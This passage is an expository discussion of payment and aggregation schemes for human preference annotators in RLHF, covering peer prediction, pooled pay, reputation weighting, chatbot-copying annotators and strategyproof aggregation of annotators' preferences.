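*Carrot and Stick* assumes that annotators already have opinions and studies only whether they report them truthfully. Real annotators first decide whether to read what they are labelling, and then what to click. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, 2025) models both decisions together, under assumptions that match those of reward modelling, and sets out three properties that a payment scheme should have.

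- Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility concerns outcomes in which annotators settle on labels without having judged the answers.
- ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility is a form of the condition that honesty is best when others are honest.
- Effort competitiveness concerns whether effort pays.

Manyika and colleagues "hope to prove" that their proposed scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three, but it has not yet been shown to satisfy any. Their contribution so far is a clearer account of what a scheme should achieve. This is useful because a scheme can reward honest reports from annotators who have read the answers and still leave them better off not reading.

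### Honest only if the others are

In an auction such as the explore-then-commit design by Chen and colleagues, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a bidder whatever her rivals do. Under every peer-prediction rule above, honesty is only an equilibrium, so it is best for each annotator as long as enough of the others are honest.

If only half of Rosa's peers read and the rest toss coins, her average gain from reading under the rule with a third answer falls from $2 to $1, which no longer covers her cost. Doubling the stakes to $33.33 makes reading worth $4 when everyone reads and $2 when half do. If fewer than half read, she does better to guess, and so does everyone else with the same cost. So the group can get stuck with nobody reading, even though everyone would earn more if they all read.

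Test questions don't have this weakness, because the buyer's answer key doesn't depend on what other annotators do. Lehmann therefore advises against peer comparison wherever a buyer can verify the answers.

The weakness also affects the bids if a buyer combines peer payments with an auction. Suppose each winner receives the auction price plus the peer payment with doubled stakes, minus a fixed $4, so that the amount added to the auction price averages zero when everyone reads. Reading still costs Rosa $2, and clicking without reading costs her nothing.

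| Share of peers who read | Rosa's best bid | What she does if she wins |
|---|---|---|
| All | $2 | Reads |
| Three-quarters | $3 | Reads |
| Half | $4 | Reads or guesses |
| None | $4 | Guesses |

If everyone expects careful work, the combination works well. Guessing costs a winner $4 on average, so careful readers with lower costs outbid the guessers. But Rosa's best bid now depends on what the others do, so she has to predict how carefully strangers will work.

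She can also lose money through no fault of her own. If she bids her true cost of $2 per label, wins at a price of $3 and reads carefully, she makes $1 per label when her peers are careful but loses $1 per label when half of them guess. The auction's guarantee of individual rationality now depends on other people's effort.

The buyer could return part of the $4 when labels look careless, but that would make it cheaper to join a group that had agreed to guess. Lehmann describes a 2011 design by Papakonstantinou and others that first holds a second-price auction and uses it to set the later payments high enough to cover the cost of effort. The design still scores each report against a combination of other people's reports.

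If annotators who label the same comparisons also compete for the next job, one may gain by making another look bad. *Carrot and Stick* does not consider annotators who want to reduce other people's rewards. A buyer can limit this risk by comparing each annotator's labels with those of people who aren't competing for the same jobs.

### What people did when researchers paid them this way

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to such payments. Players on Mechanical Turk imagined that they were children who had each secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears from the same house. The house was equally likely to be one that gave out M&M's 20% of the time or one that gave them out 70% of the time. Each player then claimed to have one of the two sweets. Nearly 2,000 people played, for 20 or 30 rounds. Most played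 in groups of three or four and were paid according to how their claims compared with those of the others in their group. The rest played alone for a fixed payment.

In the first version, two players who both claimed M&M's got $1.50 each, and two who both claimed gummy bears got $1.20 each. If their claims differed, the one who claimed M&M's got 10 cents and the one who claimed gummy bears got 30 cents. If everyone was honest, players earned an average of 91 cents. Over 20 rounds, the share of groups in which everyone claimed M&M's, regardless of what they had received, rose from 8% to about 46%. No more than 5% of groups ended up honest.

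The researchers then tried to make it harder for players to coordinate on lying. When they paid $1.50 for a match on either sweet, 36% of groups settled on reporting gummy bears, the slightly more common one. Two rules for groups of four, both more complicated, prevented most of this coordination, but no group settled on honesty. Two-thirds of those who played alone, for a flat 90 cents a round, were honest throughout.

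This is strong evidence that people can find a profitable shared lie without talking to each other, but weaker evidence in favour of flat pay for preference labels. Players in the game learned their sweet without effort, so honesty saved them from having to think up a strategy, whereas an annotator has to read two answers before she has anything honest to report. Players in groups also met the same few people every round and saw a summary of past claims, but a labelling platform can change the peers every time and hide their labels. The experiment also used older rules, which lack the subtraction that makes blind agreement worthless. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) proves that under Correlated Agreement, which includes that subtraction, certain kinds of trial-and-error learners end up honest when there are two labels.

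Later results look better, though many test something slightly different. Lehmann reviews an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Those whose pay depended on matching a set of expert forecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no reward for accuracy. They were nearly as accurate as those scored against the real outcomes, took as long, and consulted as many sources. But the experts were a separate group who were themselves paid for accuracy, so their forecasts served almost as an answer key.

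A rule related to *Peer Truth Serum* improved data quality by a small but significant amount in two other studies, one of students grading one another and one of online workers reporting on themselves. Lehmann cautions that it is unclear whether the participants understood the rule.

In most experiments with the Bayesian truth serum, researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring rule. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method. In work by Ray Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, while those who were also told that honesty paid said 47%. The statement alone may explain that difference. In another of their experiments, participants received no such statement and only saw their scores after each question. They claimed to recognise fewer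 made-up names as the survey went on, which Lehmann counts as weak evidence for the scoring rule itself.

A buyer who uses that statement also promises more than the theory supports, since honesty earns the most only if others are honest and the assumptions about their beliefs hold. Annotators who do this work for months might well discover this. After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too limited to recommend them for business or policy, and that simpler schemes would be easier to test. None of these experiments paid people to compare AI answers.

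### When annotators consult the same chatbot

All the rules so far rely on the assumption that annotators' labels are related mainly because they judged the same answers. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016), by Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, drops that assumption. It shows that when annotators also share a clue that takes less effort to observe, such as an answer's length, no rule in the broad class it studies can ensure that honesty is always the best outcome for everyone.

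The buyer could also occasionally check labels against the truth. The researchers prove that fewer checks are needed without peer payments than with them. Checks always have to make effort worthwhile for an individual annotator, but when peer payments are also used, they must outweigh what she would lose by leaving a group that agrees on the easy clue. A buyer who already has good test questions therefore has a strong reason to leave peer payments out.

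A chatbot is a much better clue than length. Suppose two people who copy the same chatbot give the same label 95% of the time, while careful experts agree 71.4% of the time. Subtracting agreement on unrelated items, about 50% in both cases, leaves 45 points for the copiers and 21 for the experts, so the copiers earn more than twice as much without reading anything.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, remove most of the advantage of copying a chatbot's labels by having the buyer run a chatbot too. They group the comparisons by the buyer's chatbot's label and apply the bonus and penalty within each group. Where that label is "first", two annotators who copy a chatbot will nearly always click "first", both on the same comparison and on different ones, so the bonus and penalty nearly cancel and their score is close to zero.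 Annotators score well only by agreeing with each other in ways that the buyer's chatbot's label doesn't predict.

The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, each labelled by two ordinary annotators and two experts. They replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, chose at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The method scored a randomly chosen real annotator above a randomly chosen cheat about 85% of the time. Four older methods did so 65% to 70% of the time, and in their worst tenth of trials all four did so less than half the time.

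The result depends on the buyer correctly guessing which chatbot people use. When the buyer's model differed from the one the cheats used, copied labels often stayed clearly related to human ones even after the sorting. The guarantee also covers only simple cheating, such as copying every label or reading some pairs and guessing the rest. Someone who read the answers and blended her view with the chatbot's could still gain.

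Annotators can also now use much better models than the ones in the test. Before the sorting, GPT-4's labels were already more closely related to an expert's than two experts' labels were to each other. As chatbots get better at predicting what people prefer, the sorting leaves less human agreement to reward. A careful annotator whose tastes the chatbot predicts well then earns little more than someone who copied it.

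## Does a long working relationship make honest labels cheaper?

A buyer who keeps the same annotators for months can wait and pay for many labels at once. The buyer can also use past labels to decide how much work, pay or influence each annotator gets later. Both methods can make careful labels cheaper, but they work only if the buyer can eventually check the labels and annotators expect to still be working there, and to be paid, when that happens.

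### One payment for many labels

Suppose Rosa labels one comparison in each of 20 slots, and the buyer can later check them all. Reading costs her $2 a label. She is right 80% of the time if she reads and 50% if she guesses, and the buyer can't ask for a deposit. If the buyer pays for each label separately, it has to offer $6.67 for a right answer to get her to read. Over the 20 labels, she earns an average total of $107 for reading that costs her $40, and she would earn $67 by guessing.

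Now suppose the buyer waits until the end and pays $70 if at least 14 labels are right. If Rosa reads everything, she passes 91% of the time and earns an average of $64. Someone who guesses passes 6% of the time and earns an average of $4.

Rosa could also read most of the comparisons and guess the rest. If she reads 19, her last label matters only if exactly 13 of those 19 are right, which happens 9.5% of the time. Reading the last comparison raises her chance of passing by 0.3 × 9.5%, or about 2.9 percentage points. That is worth just over $2, which is barely enough for her to read all 20, and a payment of $69 would not be enough. If she planned to guess everything, reading one or two comparisons wouldn't help her much, but reading all 20 earns her a profit of $24, compared with $4 for guessing.

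A higher pass mark or a longer series makes careful labels even cheaper. The buyer could use any of these contracts to get Rosa to read everything.

| Contract | Reader's average pay per label | Guesser's average pay per label | Chance a reader gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.67 for each right label | $5.33 | $3.33 | almost 0% |
| $70 for 14 of 20 | $3.20 | $0.20 | 9% |
| $52 for 15 of 20 | $2.09 | $0.05 | 20% |
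| $220 for 75 of 100 | $2.01 | almost $0 | 9% |

The cheaper contracts are hard on people whose honest opinions differ from the buyer's key. On average, a careful annotator who matches the key 75% of the time would make $15 under the $70 contract, but lose $8 under the $52 contract and $78 under the $220 one. The buyer must also keep the scores secret until the end, because Rosa would stop reading once she knew she had passed or could no longer pass.

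Pooled pay also makes truthful bidding easier to achieve. When the buyer paid for each label separately, it needed a deposit of $5 a label, or $100 for 20 labels, to stop guessers from underbidding. With the $70 payment, a deposit of $4 for the whole series is enough. Rosa then averages $60 for reading, the same $3 a label as before. If $4 is too much to ask for in advance, the buyer can withhold it from her pay for earlier work.

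Bids still won't be exactly truthful, because winners can guess some labels without reading the comparisons. Someone whose reading cost is $2.50 a label would make the most by reading 18 comparisons and guessing two. She would make $10.55 instead of the $10 she'd make by reading all 20, so she has a reason to bid slightly less than the cost of reading everything.

### Reviews that decide who stays

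In 1985 the economist Roy Radner studied a similar arrangement, which he called a review strategy, for long relationships between a principal and an agent. The principal adds up the agent's results over a fixed period instead of reacting to each one, then compares the total with a pass mark set a little below what an honest agent would expect to achieve. An agent who passes starts a new review, while one who fails goes through a period of worse terms before getting another chance.

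For annotators, the worse terms could be a suspension. Suppose the buyer pays Rosa a flat $3 a label and reviews her after every 20 labels, again with a pass mark of 14. She makes $20 per review period if she reads and $60 if she guesses. If she is patient, the buyer can make her read every label by suspending her for six review periods whenever she fails. But even if she reads every label, she will sometimes fail through bad luck, and would spend about a third of her time suspended.

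Radner showed that this waste can be made arbitrarily small if both sides are patient enough. Longer reviews separate bad luck from low effort more reliably, so the principal can use a more forgiving pass mark. A buyer who has promised annotators a minimum number of slots could use the same threat, as long as the promise lapses after a failed review.

### More weight for accurate annotators

A buyer can reward accurate annotators with influence over the model as well as money. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Hao and Duan (2024) proposed weighting each annotator by her past accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* extends the design. The platform trains its model on the weighted average of the probabilities that annotators report, and updates the weights once it learns which answers were right.

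A carelessly chosen update rule rewards exaggeration. In an example from the 2026 paper, a worker gets a weight of 1 if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome (1 or 0), 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Suppose she thinks the first answer has a 60% chance of being right. If she reports 0.6, she gets 0.5 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 0.3. If she reports 0.8, she gets 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, an average of 0.6.

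Hao and Duan's update uses the squared difference between the report and the outcome:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α is the step size, which sets how strongly the platform reacts to errors. The update applies the quadratic scoring rule to weights instead of dollars, so a worker expects the smallest error when she reports what she believes. Each update multiplies her current weight, so a larger expected error in one slot lowers all her expected later weights by the same proportion. Honest reporting therefore maximizes her expected total weight over all T slots if she regards outcomes in different slots as independent.

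The platform's regret is the squared error of its weighted average, added up over all slots, minus that of the best single worker. With N workers and a suitable step size, it is at most

3 × √((T ln N) / 2)

For five workers and 500 slots, the limit is about 60, or 0.12 per slot. Always reporting 50% would give a squared error of 0.25 per slot, so this guarantee is useful. But the 2026 paper suggests weekly updates, and 500 weeks is almost ten years. Over 20 slots, the limit is 0.6 per slot, which is too high to be useful.

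The 2026 paper also claims that regret grows no faster than √T when the platform can ask only one worker in each slot. The proof doesn't establish this, because one step replaces 1/N with 2β/N, where β is a fixed amount that the rule adds to a worker's weight at each update. That step is valid only if β is at least one-half, but the paper sets it close to zero. The rest of a worker's weight shrinks whenever that worker makes errors. If even the best worker makes substantial errors, β eventually makes up most of every weight, and the platform chooses workers almost at random. In the paper's simulation, the best worker's reports were always within 0.1 of the truth, so this problem had little chance to appear.

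### What the experiments tested

The 2024 simulations used summaries of Reddit posts but generated the preferences at random. For the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether a radio channel was busy or idle. The data came from about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions, and the "workers" were radio receivers of varying quality. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 tests, the proposed weights did better than five other ways of combining the reports.

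Neither paper used feedback from people. The 2026 test also counted only the questions that the fine-tuned model got right and the original model got wrong, so it left out any that the model got wrong only after fine-tuning.

The size of the advantage is also hard to explain by incentives alone. One of the losing methods was Hedge, a standard rule that multiplies a worker's weight by e^(−η × squared error), where η is the step size. Hedge isn't exactly truthful, but with five workers, 20 rounds and the step size recommended for Hao and Duan's own rule, a worker who is 80% sure does best to report about 83%. That exaggeration seems too small to ruin the training data, so the result may depend on how the experiment simulated dishonest workers.

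### Outcomes that arrive later

The guarantee depends on the platform finding out what was true. In the 2026 paper's main example, drivers report whether a road is congested, and sensors under the road later settle the question. The record doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong with probability ε, a worker who believes p does best to report

(1 − 2ε)p + ε

With a 10% error rate, someone who is 90% sure should report 82%. The paper's limit on average regret rises per slot by twice the error rate. Here that is 0.2, nearly as much as the error from always reporting 50%.

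*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation* acknowledges that such records don't exist for ordinary crowdsourcing, such as work on Mechanical Turk. Most preference labels have the same problem. Sensors can show whether a road was blocked, but nothing that happens later will show which of two condolence letters was more tactful.

In their 2024 paper, Hao and Duan take the outcome from customers' experience of the trained model. Annotators would then do best to predict what customers will like, using their own opinions only as evidence of that. This might suit a developer who wants a popular chatbot, but not one who pays a lawyer to spot bad legal answers that customers like. Using the majority of annotators' labels as the outcome would be worse. The 2026 paper shows that a common statistical method that does this gives annotators a reason to side with the majority.

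Both papers also assume that workers already have their opinions. They don't ask whether extra weight would make anyone read more carefully.

### Raw weight or share of the total

Hao and Duan assume that workers want a large raw weight, but a worker's influence depends on her share of the total. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, point out that doubling every weight would leave everyone's influence unchanged. Paying workers by raw weight would also be odd, because Hao and Duan's rule can only lower weights. With five workers and 500 slots, a worker who is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% confidence would finish with 1.4% of her starting weight. A buyer who wanted to pay by weight would have to rescale everyone's weights, and pay would then depend on shares again.

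Workers who care about their share of the total weight can gain slightly by lying. Suppose Uma and Wes have equal weights and α is 0.5. Uma thinks the first answer has a 50% chance of being right, and Wes reports 90%. Extra weight raises Uma's share most when Wes's weight is close to hers, which it will be if the first answer is right. She therefore cares slightly more about doing well in that case, and her best report is about 51%. Lying raises her expected share by less than a thousandth of a percentage point.

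Freeman and colleagues had already given an example of this for the same update. In it, all the other experts are certain that an event won't happen. With three experts and a step size of 0.5, someone who thinks that the event is as likely as not does best to report about 53%. The paper's remedy is to update the shares directly:

new share = old share × (1 − η × (own squared error − average squared error))

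The average counts each expert in proportion to her share, so the new shares always add up to 1 and need no rescaling. Uma's new share is now

0.5 − 0.125 × (her squared error − Wes's squared error)

She can't affect Wes's error, so her best choice is to report 50%, which minimises her own. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024) describes the general principle that experts who care about the next round will be honest if their chance of selection changes linearly with their loss.

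With K experts, regret under this rule is at most 2√(T ln K), slightly lower than Hao and Duan's limit of about 2.1√(T ln N). A platform can therefore allow for workers who care about their shares without weakening its guarantee. Freeman and colleagues also tested the rule on forecasts of 267 American football games from a public contest. The rule did about as well as the standard rule on the same forecasts, though somewhat worse than Hedge.

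### Experts who plan ahead

Freeman and colleagues' guarantee covers only an expert's share in the next round. Experts who look further ahead can sometimes gain by lying, though only negligibly in the paper's examples. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) describes an earlier result that, in effect, Hedge also leads far-sighted experts to report almost honestly. They do worse if their reports differ from their beliefs by more than roughly 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that is on the order of one percentage point.

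Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found the first rule that is exactly truthful for far-sighted experts and has an average regret that shrinks to zero. Before each round, the platform holds a lottery for every past event. It picks one expert at random and gives her a penalty point with probability

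1/2 + 1/4 × her loss on that event

The platform then follows the expert with the fewest points, and redraws all the points before the next round. For each event, only the expert the platform picks can receive a point, so her report matters only when her rivals get no point for that event. Accuracy is then worth the same to her whichever way the event turns out. Uma gained by lying because extra weight was worth more to her in one outcome than in the other.

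Exact honesty increases regret, which grows like √(TN), apart from a logarithmic factor, instead of √(T ln N). For 50 experts, that is about 3.6 times as large, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. If the platform sees only one expert's report per round, regret grows roughly as T^(2/3) × N^(1/3). Experts must also believe that events in different rounds are independent. Experts would gain so little from the lies this rule prevents that a buyer might reasonably prefer the simpler rule from 2020.

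### Learning the right bonus without an answer key

In *Sequential Peer Prediction*, Liu and Chen (2016) study a buyer who never learns the right answers. The buyer pays workers a bonus based on Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards agreement on the same item and subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Because the buyer doesn't know how much pay would make effort worthwhile for the workers, the buyer has to try different bonuses and see how carefully they work.

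The buyer estimates accuracy from how often two annotators agree. If everyone is right with probability a, two people agree with probability

m = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = 1/2 + √(2m − 1) / 2

If pairs of annotators agree 68% of the time, each is right 80% of the time, assuming that every item has a right answer and everyone is equally accurate. But if annotators are careful and have different tastes, the buyer will mistake their disagreement for low effort and may raise the bonus needlessly.

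Annotators may also try to mislead a buyer who is learning what bonus to offer, by working carelessly whenever the bonus is low so that only a high one seems to get results. To prevent this, Liu and Chen divide annotators at random into two groups. The buyer uses labels from one group to set the bonus for the other, and compares each annotator only with people in her own group. Her labels then never affect her own later bonus, so she gains nothing in future rounds by being careless today.

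Annotators are in equilibrium when each one reads whenever the effort required is low enough and always reports honestly. No other equilibrium that Liu and Chen consider pays annotators more, though reversing every label pays the same. Liu and Chen also show that a group can't sustain a simple agreement to hold back effort until the bonus rises, because each member would break it whenever a label was easy enough.

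Two kinds of cheating remain possible. Someone with an account in each group could use one account to raise the other's bonus. Annotators could also agree to click the first answer on odd-numbered items and the second on even-numbered ones, which earns the highest possible score without reading anything. Liu and Chen prevent this by assigning items at random and shuffling their numbers. But shuffling can't hide which answer is longer, so annotators could agree to choose by length instead.

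Learning is also slow. Regret over T slots grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average regret per slot to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many slots. In a project of 10,000 slots, the buyer would test ten bonus levels about 920 times each, leaving only about 800 slots to use the best one.

### Annotators who learn by trial and error

Few annotators will work out an equilibrium, and they are more likely to try something and repeat it if it earns them points. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* showed that some learners of this kind end up honest under Correlated Agreement when there are two annotators and two possible labels. In the version studied, an annotator gains a point for matching her peer's current label and loses one for matching the peer's previous label. If she always clicks the first answer, the next round's penalty cancels each point she gains for a match, so her total stays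 between −1 and 1. Honest labels can keep earning points, and they earn more when the other annotator is honest too.

This doesn't work for all learners. An annotator has no regret in the long run if no fixed strategy would have earned noticeably more on average. The paper proves that, for any payment rule that depends on a fixed number of past rounds, two annotators can meet this standard without ever settling on honest labels. They can agree on a sequence of clicks as soon as the buyer announces the rule.

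A later version of the paper corrects its main theorem, which now also requires the learners to stop experimenting quickly enough once one strategy is ahead. Without this condition, the proof shows only that the probability of choosing the winning strategy approaches 1. The corrected version also says that the simulations don't verify the theorem, because the code generated data that break one of its assumptions.

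Even under the corrected theorem, both annotators may learn to reverse every label, which pays as well as honesty. A developer who trained on those labels would teach its model to prefer the worse answers. Peer payments alone are therefore not a reliable safeguard, but a few test questions would reveal the reversal.

### The last slots

When pay or influence depends on a track record, careful work becomes less valuable as the end approaches. Suppose five annotators with equal shares each label one comparison per slot for 500 slots. The buyer later learns the right answers, updates the shares by Freeman and colleagues' rule, and divides $15 per slot among the annotators according to their shares. Reading reduces an annotator's expected squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, which raises her share by about 0.08 percentage points and earns her 1.2 cents more in each remaining slot. Reading costs $2,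 so it stops being worthwhile with about 163 slots left, and nobody reads during the last third of the project.

A known end date is worse for a buyer who relies on suspensions. During the last review, Rosa has no future work to lose, so she guesses. A buyer who expects this won't hire her for that review. The review before it then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. It helps to keep the end date uncertain or to make a final payment depend on the quality of the last labels.

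### Annotators with little to lose

Losing a job hurts only if the job pays more than it costs to do. With reviews of 20 labels and a pass mark of 14, even a perfectly patient Rosa won't read every label unless she makes at least 30 cents on each, however long the suspension. Her work costs her $2 per label, so the buyer has to pay at least $2.30. An auction with many bidders could easily push the price below that, saving the buyer money on each label but taking away the profit that makes annotators want to stay.

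Uncertainty about the future weakens the threat of dismissal further. At $3 a label, Rosa makes $20 per review. If the project has more than about a one-in-six chance of closing after each review, even permanent dismissal for failing a review won't make her read everything. Labelling projects sometimes close suddenly. Mercor replaced its $21-an-hour project for Meta with a $16 one. After that, a promise of future work at a good rate would probably not persuade many of those workers to read more carefully.

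### New accounts

Annotators can leave a bad record behind by opening a new account. Under Hao and Duan's rule, even an annotator with a good record can benefit from doing this, because every weight starts at 1 and then falls. With the step size for five workers and 500 slots, the weight of an annotator with a low average squared error of 0.1 falls to 0.59 after 100 slots. If new accounts start at 1, she can get back to 1 by registering again.

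The platform can give newcomers a lower starting weight, but this delays good new annotators. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation* proves a limit on how long a more accurate newcomer needs to overtake an established worker:

ln(established weight ÷ newcomer's weight) / (α × difference in average squared error)

If the newcomer starts with a tenth of the established worker's weight and has a squared error 0.1 lower, the limit is about 430 slots, most of a 500-slot project. Checking identities lets newcomers start on better terms, though people can still rent or share verified accounts.

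### Pay that may never arrive

Pooled pay also requires annotators to trust the buyer. Under the $70 contract, Rosa does $40 worth of work before she receives anything, and the buyer saves $70 by reporting that 13 labels were right instead of 14.

A little distrust can undo most of the savings. Suppose Rosa thinks there is a 5% chance that the buyer will cheat her or the project will collapse before payday. She would still accept the $70 contract, but the buyer would have to raise the payment to about $74 to keep her reading every label. She would turn down the $220 contract, because she would lose $9 on average. To reduce the risk, a third party could hold the money and check the scores. Paying more often would also put less of Rosa's money at risk, but each payment would then depend on fewer labels, which would make guessing more profitable again.

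## What if annotators care how the model turns out?

Some annotators want to influence the model as well as earn money. A nurse who labels medical answers may think that chatbots reassure people too quickly, and someone with strong political views may want the model to share them. These annotators have a good reason to read carefully. The problem is that they may form an honest opinion and then overstate it in their labels.

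Suppose three annotators rate how cautious a medical answer should be, from 0 to 10, and the buyer trains the model to match the average. Xenia thinks 4 is right, Yusuf 5 and Zoe 9. If all three are honest, the average is 6. Zoe can raise it to 6.33, closer to what she wants, by reporting 10. Xenia can lower it to 4.67 by reporting 0. If both exaggerate, the average is 5, and the buyer wrongly concludes that Xenia and Zoe disagree completely.

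The buyer could use the median, or middle rating, instead of the average. The median of the honest ratings is 5, and Zoe can't raise it by reporting 10. She could move it only by reporting less than 5, which would take the model further from what she wants. The economist Hervé Moulin analysed this property of medians in 1980. But the median doesn't reflect how far Zoe's view is from the others, and using it doesn't reveal whose judgement is best. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* proves that when there is a right answer to find, the median's regret can grow in proportion to the number of slots.

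The usual quality checks don't stop this kind of lie, because Zoe can answer every test question correctly and exaggerate only on close calls. Peer payments discourage her only if they outweigh her interest in the model. Under the rule that subtracts chance agreement, honesty was worth $1.80 more per label to Vera than hiding her view, so she would lie if steering the model were worth more than that to her.

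One person has little influence in a large pool. If 100 people rated the answer, Zoe's exaggeration would move the average by 0.01. The risk is greater when only a few specialists cover a subject, or when people with a shared aim sign up together. Research on steering is mostly theory and simulation, so it is hard to say how often hired annotators try it.

### Lying with clicks

An annotator who can only choose between two answers can't overstate a rating, but she may still gain by choosing the one she thinks is worse. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this can happen because training on pooled labels resembles a Borda count, an election rule that ranks options by how many head-to-head votes they win in total.

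Suppose five annotators each compare every pair of three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. The two who prefer B can make it the winner by choosing C over A, although they think A is better than C.

| | Votes for A | Votes for B | Votes for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| Two people click C over A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Whether the lie helps the people who tell it depends on how the developer uses the scores. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that chooses between two answers at random, with odds that reflect the annotators' votes. With such a model, the two people who clicked C over A would get C more often when the choice was between A and C, but they would not get B more often. In this setting, ordinary RLHF is strategyproof, meaning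 that nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The proof assumes that annotators always click the answer they prefer and that the training comparisons are typical of the model's later use.

If annotators instead follow the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who slightly prefers A might click it only 60% of the time. She could gain by clicking it every time, which is hardly lying, since she does prefer A. But reinforcement learning pushes a model towards the highest-scoring answer, so real training is probably closer to an election with one winner, where the lie about C does help the annotator.

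Counting votes also ignores how much people care. If nine people mildly prefer an answer that badly harms a tenth person, a model that follows the preference of a randomly chosen person will give that answer 90% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this method can lose almost all of the achievable benefit. The loss was limited in their four datasets of real choices, one of which came from 2,387 people comparing AI answers.

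### How much damage one annotator can do

To account for how strongly annotators feel, a developer can estimate each annotator's tastes separately, add them up and choose the model with the highest total. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows how an annotator can exploit this. In a version of the paper's example, Xenia cares only about detail and Yusuf only about warmth.

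| | Detail | Warmth | Worth to Xenia | Worth to Yusuf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

If both label honestly, the developer chooses A. But Xenia can label as if she disliked warmth as much as she likes detail. A then seems worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and the developer chooses B. Xenia gains 0.25 and Yusuf loses 0.5.

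An annotator's lie can harm the others far more than it benefits the liar. Suppose nine annotators each get 1 unit of benefit from an accurate answer and nothing from a rival answer full of bullet points. Zoe gets nothing from the accurate answer and 0.01 from the rival. If she falsely claims that the rival is worth 10 to her, the developer chooses it, and the total benefit falls from 9 to 0.01.

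Kleine Buening and colleagues use examples like this to prove that a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their proof, one person can report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined. A developer could block that lie by giving everyone's tastes the same overall strength, but Xenia's kind of lie could still work.

A rule that makes honesty each annotator's best strategy can also produce a much worse result. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if an election has at least three possible winners and voters may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule without randomness is to let one fixed voter decide. Kleine Buening and colleagues apply this result to training. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them, and all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The shared choice is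 worth 9.9 in total, but a rule that follows one person picks an answer worth about 1. Choosing that person at random doesn't help. In general, with k annotators, any strategyproof rule can be k times worse than the best choice.

That is a worst case, and real annotators' disagreements rarely follow such a neat pattern. The theorem also doesn't apply when there are only two answers to choose from, where a simple majority vote is strategyproof.

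### Taking the median of people's tastes

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that makes honesty nearly the best choice without payments. The developer first uses each annotator's labels to estimate, with a margin of error, how much weight she gives to each feature of an answer, such as detail or warmth. It then takes the median weight for each feature and chooses the model that does best under the least favourable weights within those margins. If three people's weights on warmth are −1, 1 and 2, the median is 1, and it stays at 1 if the third person pretends hers is 10.

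The method works only if the developer can adjust every feature independently. If so, the best model has as much warmth as possible when the median weight is positive and as little as possible when it is negative. An annotator who likes warmth can't turn a negative median positive by exaggerating, because her own weight is already above zero. When Xenia lied, more detail meant less warmth, so this condition failed. It will often fail in practice too, since an answer can't be both very brief and very thorough.

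Honesty is only approximately best because the developer must estimate the weights. An annotator who likes warmth only a little might, by chance, produce labels that suggest she dislikes it. She can guard against this by always clicking the warmer answer. The most she can gain from such tactics shrinks like √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons she labels, as long as those comparisons cover all the ways the model might behave.

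The bound on how far the model falls short of the best one has two parts, which grow like √(d/k) and k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of labels from each. Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second. Ignoring constants and the effect of which comparisons people label, the two parts are equal when n = k³, so 100 annotators would each need to provide a million labels. The method may do much better than its bound, but a buyer with an ordinary budget can take little reassurance from the bound itself.

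The proof also assumes that the median and the average of a large group are nearly the same, which isn't true when opinions are lopsided. If 70% of annotators have a weight of −1 on warmth and 30% have a weight of 4, the average is 0.5 but the median is −1. The method would then remove as much warmth as possible, although adding warmth would benefit people more in total. Hiring more annotators would not fix this.

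### Charging people for influence

Payments are another way to make people report how strongly they feel. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) considers groups that share the cost of one model, such as several hospitals in a city. Each group reports its size and a reward model that scores every possible answer. The provider then trains the model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

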